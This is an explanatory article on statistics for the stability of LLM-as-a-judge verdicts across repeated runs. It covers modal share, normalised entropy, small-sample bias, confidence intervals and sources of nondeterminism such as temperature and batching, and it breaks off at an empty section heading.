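# Measuring how stable an LLM's verdict is across repeated runs: modal share, normalised entropy and ordinal spread

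## What is being measured when the same scenario is judged several times?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A developer gives the model a text, grading instructions and a list of permitted labels, and the model returns one of the labels. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) credits its popularity to MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark whose creators reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Leaderboards that rank language models now rely on these verdicts, and safety evaluators use the same method to grade how harmful a text is.

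A model that judges the same text ten times may give one label seven times and another three times. Three statistics can summarise this disagreement for a single text: modal share (the proportion of replies that give the most common label), normalised entropy (how evenly the replies are spread over the possible labels) and ordinal spread (how far apart the replies are when the labels have an order).

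Suppose an LLM grades a transcript in which a chatbot answers a question about painkiller doses. The LLM is the *judge*, and the transcript and grading instructions together are the *scenario*. A *run* is one judgment of the scenario, which is the same in every run, and $n$ is the number of runs. Each run returns a *verdict*, which is one of $K$ categories, and $n_k$ is the number of runs that return category $k$. Categories with an order form a *severity scale*. The worked examples use a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (critical), so $K = 5$.

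For a given scenario, the judge has some probability $p_k$ of returning each category $k$. These probabilities add up to 1 and make up the *verdict distribution*. Stability is a property of this distribution, which nobody observes directly. The evaluator estimates each $p_k$ from the proportion of runs that returned that category, $n_k/n$, and these estimates are poor when $n$ is 3 or 5.

Suppose the judge returns a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The chance that three runs all agree is $0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$, so more than a quarter of three-run tests would show a perfectly steady verdict from a judge that is not far from tossing a coin. Over ten runs, the chance of unanimity drops to about 0.6%. Ten runs can still mislead, because a judge that departs from its usual verdict one time in ten will give that verdict in all ten runs about 35% of the time.

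This arithmetic requires independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which take some care to arrange. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists memory, retrieved documents and the way software assembles the prompt among the things that can make a supposed repetition a different request. A provider may also change the model version between runs. If the service caches its reply and returns it for every identical request, ten runs provide only one independent draw. Ayyagari re-ran four judges on Google's cloud platform and could rule out full caching because some verdicts changed, but could not rule out occasional caching, which would make the measured variation too low.

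### Why identical requests give different verdicts

The plainest cause is deliberate. An LLM writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these scores fixed, the top candidate's probability is 0.869 at $T = 0.5$, 0.637 at $T = 1$ and 0.453 at $T = 2$.

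If the judge outputs only a single digit, the verdict distribution is the distribution over the digit tokens, and the effect of temperature on stability can be calculated directly. A judge that splits 60/40 between 2 and 3 at temperature 1 splits about 69/31 at temperature 0.5 and about 55/45 at temperature 2. A stability figure therefore applies only to the judge at the temperature used.

Many judges write an explanation before the verdict, and then things are less tidy. Each new token joins the text on which the next one depends, so one different word early on can alter everything after it, including the verdict. The verdict distribution becomes an average over all the explanations $e$ that the judge might have written:

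$$p_k = \sum_e P(e)\,P(k \mid e)$$

One consequence is easy to miss. Half of the possible explanations might lead almost inevitably to a 2 and the other half almost inevitably to a 3. Anyone who looked at the token probabilities in a single run would then see a judge that was nearly certain of its digit, while repeated runs would split down the middle. (The reverse also happens, of course: two explanations can differ in every sentence and end in the same verdict. Variation in wording is not variation in verdicts.)

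The random draw can be reproduced. It comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so two runs with the same seed, model and arithmetic will give the same text. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only their best effort to reproduce the output. The more common remedy is to set the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the software skip the draw and take the highest-scoring token every time.

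Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory make every run identical, but Anthropic tells developers that results are not fully deterministic even at 0.0 (the default is 1.0), on the *Method* page about temperature in the documentation for its programming tools. Some models don't offer the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts any sampling parameters.

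The variation that remains at temperature zero seems to come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so a change in the order of addition can shift their last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close. The paper includes LLM judging among the practices that assume repeatable output.

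*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes differences in the order of addition between identical requests to batching. A server groups the requests that arrive together and processes them as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects, for this case, the common explanation that a graphics processor does its sums in parallel and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. A processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time, and an LLM's calculation typically contains none of the operations in which finishing order matters.

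Thinking Machines tested this on an open model from the Qwen family with 235 billion parameters. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is clear evidence that the order of addition caused the variation, though only for one model and one prompt. It also suggests that a judge that answers in a few tokens has fewer chances to diverge than one that reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference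 paper, similarly reports that batch size and the number and version of the processors change responses, most of all in reasoning models, where small early differences lead to larger ones.

Batching is probably not the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies divergence that arises when a server reuses its earlier computation on the start of a prompt, and its experiments sent each request alone, so other requests could not affect the result. Routing is another possible cause. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and the load from other requests may affect which ones. An outsider can't check any of this for a judge behind a commercial interface. Ayyagari, whose judges still changed some verdicts at temperature zero, treats rounding, routing and hardware differences only as hypotheses about the cause.

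Evaluators who run their own model can make its output repeatable, but the model runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. Evaluators who use a hosted judge mostly can't do this. The rounding can matter above temperature zero too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which may affect sampled output. The verdict distribution of a hosted judge is therefore an average over whatever states the servers are in during the runs.

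### Re-judging, regenerating and polling

"We ran it ten times" can describe three quite different experiments, and the same formulas apply to the output of all of them.

An evaluator can store a response and *re-judge* it. In Ayyagari's study, each candidate model answered each prompt once, and every judge then graded the same stored answers ten times. Any variation in the grades for a given answer therefore comes from the judge.

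The evaluator can also *regenerate*, which means putting the question about painkillers to the chatbot afresh each time and having the judge grade each new answer. Ayyagari points out that real benchmark workflows do this and that it adds further variation. In some cases, all the variation in the grades comes from differences between the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in three answers out of ten, and the judge always grades dangerous answers 3 and the others 0, ten regenerated runs will usually return a mixture of 0s and 3s, although the judge would never change its verdict on any one text. The mixture describes the chatbot and judge together, which may be the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know how a deployed system behaves, but it can't be used to work out how much the judge varies on its own. Separating the judge's variation from the chatbot's requires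 generating several responses and judging each of them several times.

*Polling* puts the same question to many different models, usually once each. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) put 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models and computed, for each question, the entropy of the answers and the fraction of models that chose the most common answer. The median fraction was 0.85 when the models saw only the question, and 0.97 when they also received a report of relevant evidence. The same statistics are used for repeated runs, but here they measure agreement between models. Even if each of the 34 models gave the same answer on every run, the group could still be split evenly between two answers. A hospital that uses one of these models therefore can't infer from the 0.97 that its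 model would give the same answer tomorrow.

### Fragility, and what it leaves out

*Verdict fragility* is how readily the verdict changes when the same judge receives the same scenario again. Re-judging measures it directly, regenerating mixes it with variation in the responses, and polling does not measure it.

"Fragility" has another meaning in van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which calls a judgment fragile when a change in how someone tells the story, or in the instructions to the model, is likely to flip the verdict. The paper uses a separate term, self-consistency, for repetition with nothing changed. A clearer name for its sense of fragility is the *perturbation flip rate*. In principle, a judge could show no fragility under repetition and still give a verdict that depends entirely on the wording, for example by returning a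 2 every time for a story in the first person and a 3 every time for the same story in the third person. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, using the terms non-determinism and "prompt brittleness".

A stable verdict can also be wrong. If a judge grades the painkiller transcript 0 in ten runs out of ten, and the dose in it would kill someone, the verdict is stable but useless. Some errors are almost certain to repeat. For example, a judge that always prefers the first of two answers will pick the same one on every run when the order is unchanged, whichever answer is better. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), which put multiple-choice questions to models repeatedly, treats whether a model repeats its answer and whether that answer is correct as separate questions. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee correctness either.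 When Farajiamiri and colleagues supplied the evidence reports, agreement rose around a wrong answer on 11 of the 169 questions.

An evaluator cannot detect this kind of error from the runs alone, because they contain only verdicts and no outside standard. Detecting it requires human labels or a known answer.

### Ten runs on three scenarios

Suppose one judge grades three scenarios ten times each on the scale from 0 to 4, at the same temperature and with no change to the input. The table shows how many runs returned each verdict.

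| Scenario | 0 (no harm) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Which of the three verdicts is the most fragile?

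## What does the modal share say, and why is it too high with few runs?

By the simplest measure, the three verdicts are equally fragile. The commonest verdict turns up in six of the ten runs for scenario A, for scenario B and for scenario C, so each has a modal share of 0.6. The formula is the largest count divided by the number of runs:

$$M = \frac{\max_k n_k}{n}$$

If someone picked one of the ten runs at random, the chance that it carried the commonest verdict would be 0.6. (The chance that two runs agree with each other is a different quantity and usually a lower one. In scenario A, only 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree.)

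Statisticians have long used the proportion of cases outside the most common category, which Linton Freeman's 1965 statistics textbook defines as the *variation ratio*, $v = 1 - M$. It is 0.4 for each of the three scenarios. Machine-learning researchers apply it to models with built-in randomness. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) lists it as a measure of how much a model's predictions disagree across repeated random passes on one input, which is close to judging one scenario ten times.

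Two LLM papers give the modal share new names. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) calls it the Safety Stability Index, and *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) calls it verdict stability. The formula is the same, but neither experiment only repeated the same judgement. Larsen's models wrote a new response for every run, at several temperatures, and Henry and colleagues gave the model different instructions in each run.

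Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, object that a measure based on the largest probability does not reflect how the remaining probability is spread. Scenarios A, B and C show the problem. The judge's verdicts vary between neighbouring grades on A and between "no harm" and "critical" on B, while on C the minority verdicts are scattered over the whole scale. The objection does not apply when there are only two labels, because every verdict that differs from the most common one must be the other label.

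### The lowest possible value

Modal share can't fall to zero. Even if the runs spread as evenly as possible over the $K$ categories, the fullest category holds at least $n/K$ of them, rounded up to a whole run:

$$M_{\min} = \frac{\lceil n/K \rceil}{n}$$

With three runs on the five-grade severity scale, the modal share can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its floor is 1/3. The floor is 0.2 with five runs. It rises to 0.33 with six, because at least two of the six runs must get the same grade, and is 0.2 again with ten.

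Published floors are often special cases of this formula. Larsen gives 1/3 for three labels, although the lowest possible share with 20 runs is 7/20, or 0.35. Henry and colleagues give $1/n$, which is right for their three runs and four verdicts but would be wrong for five runs, where the floor is 0.4. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (2024) gives 2/3 as the maximum variation ratio for three classes, which is equivalent to Larsen's floor because the variation ratio is one minus the modal share.

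Since the floor depends on the number of labels, a modal share of 0.6 means different things on different scales. Bilson and colleagues describe a rescaled version known as Wilcox's variation ratio:

$$u = 1 - \frac{KM - 1}{K - 1}$$

This is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when all categories are equally common. A modal share of 0.6 becomes 0.5 on a five-grade scale and 0.8 on a two-label scale, which seems reasonable because 60/40 is close to the least stable split two labels allow. The rescaling corrects for $K$ but not for $n$. Three runs that all disagree score only 0.83 on the five-grade scale, because three runs can't cover five categories.

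### Ties and unreadable replies

If ten runs split five and five, the modal share is 0.5 whichever verdict the evaluator treats as the most common, but the choice of verdict is arbitrary. A judge that gives two verdicts with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 will tie in about 20% of ten-run tests. An odd number of runs prevents ties when there are only two possible verdicts, but with three, five runs can still split 2–2–1.

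Software tends to break ties silently. `argmax` in the Python library NumPy, the usual function for finding the largest entry in a list, picks the first one when several are tied. If the verdict counts are listed in order of severity from 0 to 4, a tie between "no harm" and "critical" would be recorded as "no harm". It is safer to record both verdicts, or to decide before the runs to use the more severe one.

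Bilson and colleagues also give a "universal" variation ratio that builds ties into the statistic, where $c$ is the number of categories that share first place:

$$u = \frac{K^2}{K^2 - 1}\left(1 - \frac{M}{c}\right)$$

This makes sense when the probabilities are known, but it works badly on ten runs, where most ties are due to chance. On the five-grade scale, a 5–5 split scores 0.78 and a 6–4 split scores 0.42, so changing one run's verdict changes the score by 0.36 and the modal share by 0.1.

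Some runs return no usable verdict. Suppose six runs return a 2, two return a 3, and two return a paragraph with no grade. The modal share is 6/8, or 0.75, if the evaluator drops the two unusable runs, and 0.6 if they stay in the denominator. Larsen drops them, which can hardly affect the results there because they make up less than 0.1% of cases. It would matter if a judge sometimes refused to grade a disturbing transcript. Refusing in two runs out of ten is a form of instability, so dropping those runs makes the judge look more stable than it is. Treating "no verdict" as an extra category includes them in the calculation and adds one to $K$.

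Misread replies are harder to notice because they enter the counts as ordinary verdicts. Larsen's program uses whichever of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" appears first in the judge's reply, ignoring case, so it would count a reply that began "The assistant did not refuse" as a refusal.

### Why few runs push it up

Call the judge's most probable verdict $j$. The proportion of runs that return $j$ is correct on average: over many repetitions of the whole test, $n_j/n$ averages out at $p_j$. But the modal share is the largest of all the proportions, so it is never below $n_j/n$, and it is above it whenever some other verdict happens to win. Its average must therefore be at least as high as the true value:

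$$E[M] \;\ge\; E\!\left[\frac{n_j}{n}\right] = p_j = \max_k p_k$$

The inequality is strict whenever another verdict has any chance of being the most frequent across the runs. For the judge that returns a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, three runs can give four combinations of verdicts.

| Runs returning 2 | Runs returning 3 | Probability | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.216 | 1 |
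| 2 | 1 | 0.432 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.288 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.064 | 1 |

The expected modal share is $0.28 \times 1 + 0.72 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.76$, against a true value of 0.6. All of the excess comes from the bottom two rows, where the less likely verdict occurs more often and the formula uses its share instead of the likelier verdict's share.

The same enumeration for other judges and other numbers of runs gives the expected values below.

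| True probabilities | True largest | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.6, and four at 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| five at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The error is larger for an erratic judge than for a steady one, which narrows the range of results. With three runs, a judge that picks between two verdicts at random averages 0.75, and one that picks the same verdict 60% of the time averages 0.76. These averages are too close to tell apart with any realistic number of scenarios. Even a judge that picks among five grades at random averages more than 0.5 over three runs.

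The error also depends on how the minority verdicts are spread. The second and third rows both have a true modal share of 0.6, but the expected shares at three runs are 0.76 and 0.66. The second row's figure is higher because a single minority verdict with probability 0.4 is often the most common one in the sample, while four with probability 0.1 each rarely are. An evaluator who tested both judges with three runs would conclude that the judge in the second row was steadier.

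No general correction removes the error, because its size depends on the probabilities that the evaluator is trying to estimate. The average value of any statistic computed from $n$ runs is a polynomial in the $p_k$. The largest $p_k$ is not a polynomial (with two verdicts, its graph has a corner at 0.5), so no statistic can equal it on average for every judge.

Mean modal shares from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. A mean of 0.76 from three runs per scenario and a mean of 0.65 from ten could come from the same judge. Adding scenarios doesn't help, because the estimates are biased upward and averaging doesn't remove the bias. The problem can also arise within a single study. Larsen computes the index from 20 runs for the overall figures but from five for each temperature, so the five-run averages would be higher even if temperature made no difference.

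To compare its result with another team's three-run result, the team with ten runs can average the modal share over every possible set of three runs. Scenario A's ten runs contain 120 such sets. Of these, 24 are unanimous and the other 96 have a modal share of 2/3, so the average is 0.73. This figure is no closer to the truth than the original 0.6, but it can be compared with the other team's result because both are now based on sets of three runs.

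### Intervals around the modal share

A confidence interval would normally show how uncertain an estimate from a few runs is, but the standard method, the *bootstrap*, is unreliable here. It resamples the observed runs with replacement and recomputes the statistic each time to see how much it varies. If all the runs gave the same verdict, every resample does too, so the interval has zero width.

The bootstrap can be unreliable even with far more data. *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015) simulated samples of 30 and 60 observations in five categories and measured how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true largest probability. When one category had probability 0.7, the bootstrap intervals contained it 93% of the time at both sizes. When the leading category had probability 0.3 and the other four had 0.175 each, they contained it 74% of the time with 30 observations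 and 70% with 60. When categories tie for the largest probability, the distribution of the estimate does not approach a bell curve as the sample grows, and the bootstrap does not converge on the right answer. These results suggest that a near-tie also makes the intervals unreliable at these sample sizes.

Better intervals exist, but they are wide. In the same simulation with 30 observations, the more cautious version of the paper's own method contained the true value 99% of the time, with an average width of 0.30 against the bootstrap's 0.18. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (Sachs, Gabriel and Fay, 2024) gives the largest probability as a simple example for its exact method, and proves that the method's intervals contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. The method works through every set of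 counts that could have occurred, which takes a lot of computation for large problems, but ten runs on a five-grade scale have only 1,001 possible sets. The accompanying R package, xactonomial, approximates the exact answer by random search.

### What a cut-off of 0.8 means

Evaluators often want a yes-or-no answer about whether a prompt is stable. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its modal share is below 0.8, a threshold he describes as "somewhat arbitrary". With 20 runs, at least 16 must agree for the prompt to pass. The chance of passing changes with the number of runs, both for a judge that splits 60/40 and for one that splits 90/10.

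| Runs | Agreeing runs needed | 60/40 judge passes | 90/10 judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 28% | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 42% | 92% |
| 10 | 8 | 18% | 93% |
| 20 | 16 | 5% | 96% |

With three runs, the modal share can't fall between 2/3 and 1, so the judge meets the 0.8 cut-off only if all three verdicts agree. With five runs, one verdict can differ, and the erratic judge is more likely to pass than with three. An evaluator who moved from three runs to five and kept the 0.8 cut-off would count fewer unstable scenarios, and might think the judge had become more stable when only the number of runs had changed.

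The wording of the threshold also matters. With five runs, "at least 0.8" requires four matching verdicts, while "above 0.8" requires all five, which cuts the 60/40 judge's chance of passing from 42% to 9%. A rule stated as a count, such as "at least 8 of 10 runs agree", makes both the cutoff and the number of runs explicit. The choice of count should still be justified by how often an unstable judge would pass and how often a stable one would fail.

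### Naming the wrong verdict

Many evaluators run a judge several times to take the majority verdict, and use the modal share to measure how firm that verdict is. But the most common verdict in a few runs may not be the judge's most probable one. For the 60/40 judge, the less likely verdict wins a three-run vote with probability $0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352$. The chance is 32% with five runs and 25% with eleven. About 65 runs are needed to bring it below 5%.

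Even when every run agrees, the verdict may not be the judge's most likely one. If the 60/40 judge gives the same verdict three times, there is about a 23% chance ($0.064/0.28$) that it is the less likely verdict. In that case the modal share is 1, although the verdict's true probability is 0.4.

With an even number of runs, the two verdicts can tie. Over ten runs, the 60/40 judge's less likely verdict wins outright 17% of the time and ties 20% of the time. If the evaluator breaks ties by tossing a coin, the chance of picking the less likely verdict is 27%, exactly the same as with nine runs.

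For a judge that splits 90/10, the wrong verdict gets the majority only 2.8% of the time with three runs and 0.9% with five. This happens mainly when the judge is close to evenly divided, so that it only slightly prefers one verdict to the other. How serious the error is depends on which two verdicts are competing. Reporting a 3 when the judge slightly prefers a 2 is much less serious than reporting "critical" when it slightly prefers "no harm".

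With enough runs, we can tell which verdict the judge gives most often, but that verdict can still be wrong. Henry and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to diagnose faults from recordings of Wi-Fi traffic, and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1 on whether it identified the right evidence. A single analysis scored 0.912. A majority vote over three runs, each of which proposed three diagnoses, scored 0.842, because the candidate diagnoses tended to converge on cautious verdicts such as "no issue found" even when one of them identified the fault.

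## What does normalised entropy add, and why is it too low with few runs?

Scenarios A, B and C all have a modal share of 0.6. Shannon entropy (Shannon, 1948) uses every verdict's proportion, not just the largest, so it distinguishes C, whose minority verdicts are scattered, from A and B.

Entropy starts from a measure of surprise. A verdict with probability $p$ has surprise $-\ln p$, which is 0 for a certain verdict and grows as the verdict becomes rarer: 0.51 for a probability of 0.6, 0.92 for 0.4 and 2.30 for 0.1. (The logarithm makes the surprises of independent events add up.) Entropy is the average surprise of a run:

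$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

A category with probability zero contributes nothing. Replacing the unknown $p_k$ with the observed proportions $n_k/n$ gives a *plug-in estimate*. For scenario A this is $0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.4 \times 0.916 = 0.673$ *nats*. Logarithms to base 2 would give bits instead.

Entropy is highest when all $K$ categories are equally common, and it then equals $\ln K$. Dividing by this maximum gives *normalised entropy*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the same whatever the base of the logarithm:

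$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

On the five-grade scale, $\ln 5 = 1.609$.

| Scenario | Runs per grade, 0 to 4 | Modal share | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 6, 4, 0 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| B | 6, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| C | 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.228 | 0.763 |

Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely grades that would have the same entropy, which is 1.96 for scenario A and 3.41 for scenario C. Entropy can't distinguish A from B because it depends only on the proportions, not on which grades they belong to.

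With three runs, entropy adds nothing to modal share for a single scenario. The runs can only agree, split two to one or all differ, and each pattern has its own modal share and its own entropy, so either number can be worked out from the other. It takes at least four runs for two patterns to have the same modal share but different entropy, as 2–2 and 2–1–1 do.

### What to divide by

*Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories, as above. Other papers use a different divisor but also call the result normalised. An evaluator could use the number of categories allowed, the number observed in the runs, or the smaller of $n$ and $K$, which is the most categories the runs could show.

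| Pattern of runs, $K = 5$ | Categories allowed | Categories observed | Smaller of $n$ and $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 (scenario A) | 0.418 | 0.971 | 0.418 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 (scenario C) | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| 5–5 | 0.431 | 1 | 0.431 |
| 5–4–1 | 0.586 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| 2–1 | 0.395 | 0.918 | 0.579 |
| 1–1–1 | 0.683 | 1 | 1 |

Normalising by the number of observed categories gives perverse results. It makes scenario A look less stable than scenario C. If one run in a 5–5 split moves to a third grade, the judge has become more erratic, but the score falls from 1 to 0.859. Unanimous runs give 0 divided by 0, so the evaluator has to set their score to 0 by convention. This version measures how evenly the judge uses the grades that turned up rather than how stable its verdict is.

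Dividing by the log of the number of categories allowed avoids these problems but caps the score when there are few runs. Three runs cover at most three of the five grades, so the score can't exceed $\ln 3/\ln 5 = 0.683$ even if all three differ. The third divisor removes that cap but makes scores from different numbers of runs less comparable. A 2–1 split over three runs scores 0.579, while the same proportions over nine runs, 6–3, score 0.395.

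*MAxBench* (2026), which measures the diversity of 30 outputs per prompt, divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of predefined categories for one score, and by the logarithm of the number of outputs for another, where the possible answers are open-ended. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives the logarithm of the number of runs as the maximum entropy. Its maximum of 1.609 corresponds to five runs, and so happens to equal the maximum for the five-grade scale. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which measures variation across paraphrases, the divisor has a subscript for the question, so it can differ between questions. A figure for normalised entropy therefore means little without its divisor. All the figures below use $\ln 5$ as the divisor.

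### Why few runs push it down

For the 60/40 judge, the true entropy is 0.673 nats. Three runs split two to one 72% of the time, giving an estimate of 0.637, and all agree 28% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. The average estimate is $0.72 \times 0.637 = 0.458$, about a third too low. Nearly 90% of the shortfall comes from the cases where all three runs agree.

The estimate is too low on average for every judge whose verdict can vary, as Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove in a few lines. Each category contributes $f(x) = -x \ln x$ to the entropy, and the graph of $f$ is an arch that curves downwards everywhere. *Jensen's inequality* states that for such a curve, the average height of several points on it is never more than the height of the curve at their average position. Since $n_k/n$ averages out at $p_k$:

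$$E\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\right)\right] \;\le\; f\!\left(E\!\left[\frac{n_k}{n}\right]\right) = f(p_k)$$

Adding this up over the categories gives $E[\hat H] \le H$, where $\hat H$ is the plug-in estimate. With few runs, modal share is too high and entropy is too low, so both errors make the judge look steadier than it is.

The expected normalised entropy for five judges shows how large the error can be.

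| True probabilities | True value | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.166 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.418 | 0.285 | 0.345 | 0.385 |
| 0.6, and four at 0.1 | 0.763 | 0.377 | 0.498 | 0.617 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.297 | 0.359 | 0.398 |
| five at 0.2 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.695 | 0.855 |

With three runs, the third judge's estimated entropy averages 0.377, which is half its true value and lower than the true value for the 60/40 judge. A study with three runs per scenario could therefore report less instability than a study with many runs, even if the judge in the three-run study were far more erratic.

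Changing the divisor doesn't fix the underestimate. Dividing by $\ln 3$ for three runs brings the 60/40 judge's average to 0.417, almost exactly the true figure, but the match is a coincidence. The judge that picks evenly among five grades still averages 0.758 instead of 1.

Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, note that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists. This is because entropy, like modal share, is not a polynomial in the $p_k$.

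### How far down

There is a simple approximation for the size of the error. Arora and colleagues show that the shortfall exactly equals the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the observed proportions from the true ones, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the two are close, this divergence is roughly

$$\sum_k \frac{(n_k/n - p_k)^2}{2p_k}$$

The average value of $(n_k/n - p_k)^2$ is $p_k(1-p_k)/n$, so each category with a non-zero probability adds $(1-p_k)/2n$ to the shortfall. If there are $S$ such categories, their probabilities sum to 1, and the total is $(S-1)/2n$:

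$$E[\hat H] - H \;\approx\; -\frac{S-1}{2n}$$

The formula gives the shortfall in nats. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2017) traces the formula to a 1955 paper by Miller. For the 60/40 judge, $S = 2$, and the formula gives shortfalls of 0.167, 0.100 and 0.050 at three, five and ten runs. The exact values are 0.215, 0.117 and 0.053, so the formula is close to the exact value at ten runs but underestimates the shortfall at three.

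$S$ is the number of different verdicts this judge could return for this scenario, which is often fewer than the scale allows. A judge whose verdicts on the painkiller transcript vary between 2 and 3 may never return "no harm" or "critical". Using $K = 5$ instead of $S = 2$ in the formula gives a shortfall of 0.667 nats at three runs, which is four times the approximation with the correct $S$ and about as large as the judge's entire entropy.

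Even with the correct $S$, the formula can overstate the shortfall when some verdicts are very rare. Suppose a judge returns one grade with probability 0.97 and three others with probability 0.01 each. With $S = 4$ and three runs, the formula predicts a shortfall of 0.5 nats. The judge's true entropy is only 0.168 nats, and the estimate can't go below zero, so the shortfall can't exceed 0.168. In the formula, a category with probability 0.01 adds $0.99/2n$ to the shortfall, more than the $0.6/2n$ from a category with probability 0.4. Jiao and colleagues give the next term in the series, but it contains the sum of $1/p_k$, which grows without limit as a category becomes rarer, so adding more terms doesn't give a formula that works for every judge.

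Jiao and colleagues bound the shortfall by $\ln(1 + (S-1)/n)$, a more dependable limit because it holds for any number of runs. $K$ can safely replace $S$ here, because a larger $S$ only makes the limit looser. On the five-grade scale, the expected normalised entropy is too low by at most 0.53 with three runs, 0.37 with five and 0.21 with ten.

### Adding the shortfall back

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds the approximate shortfall to the estimate. Because $S$ is unknown, evaluators often use the number of categories observed in the runs, $\hat S$:

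$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{\hat S - 1}{2n}$$

For three runs that split two to one, the corrected estimate is $0.637 + 0.167 = 0.803$. Three unanimous runs show only one category, so the estimate remains 0. The 60/40 judge's average rises from 0.458 to $0.72 \times 0.803 = 0.578$, which is closer to the true 0.673 but still too low.

But the individual estimates don't improve. Every three-run test of this judge now gives either 0 or 0.803, and 0.803 is above the maximum entropy for two possible verdicts ($\ln 2 = 0.693$). The mean squared error, which combines the bias with the variation between tests, increases from 0.128 to 0.139. The correction can therefore improve an average over many scenarios while making the estimate for a single scenario slightly worse.

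Using $K = 5$ instead of $\hat S$ would raise the unanimous scenarios above zero, but by far too much. It adds $4/6 = 0.667$ nats to every three-run estimate, so a scenario with three matching verdicts gets a normalised entropy of 0.414, almost the same as scenario A's 0.418. Three different verdicts get 1.10, which exceeds the intended maximum of 1. The scenarios' ranking doesn't change, because the addition is the same for all of them.

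A judge that gives the same verdict in all three runs may be perfectly stable, or it may split 60/40 and have matched by chance. The observed counts are identical in both cases, so no correction based only on them can distinguish the two.

### Allowing for verdicts that haven't appeared

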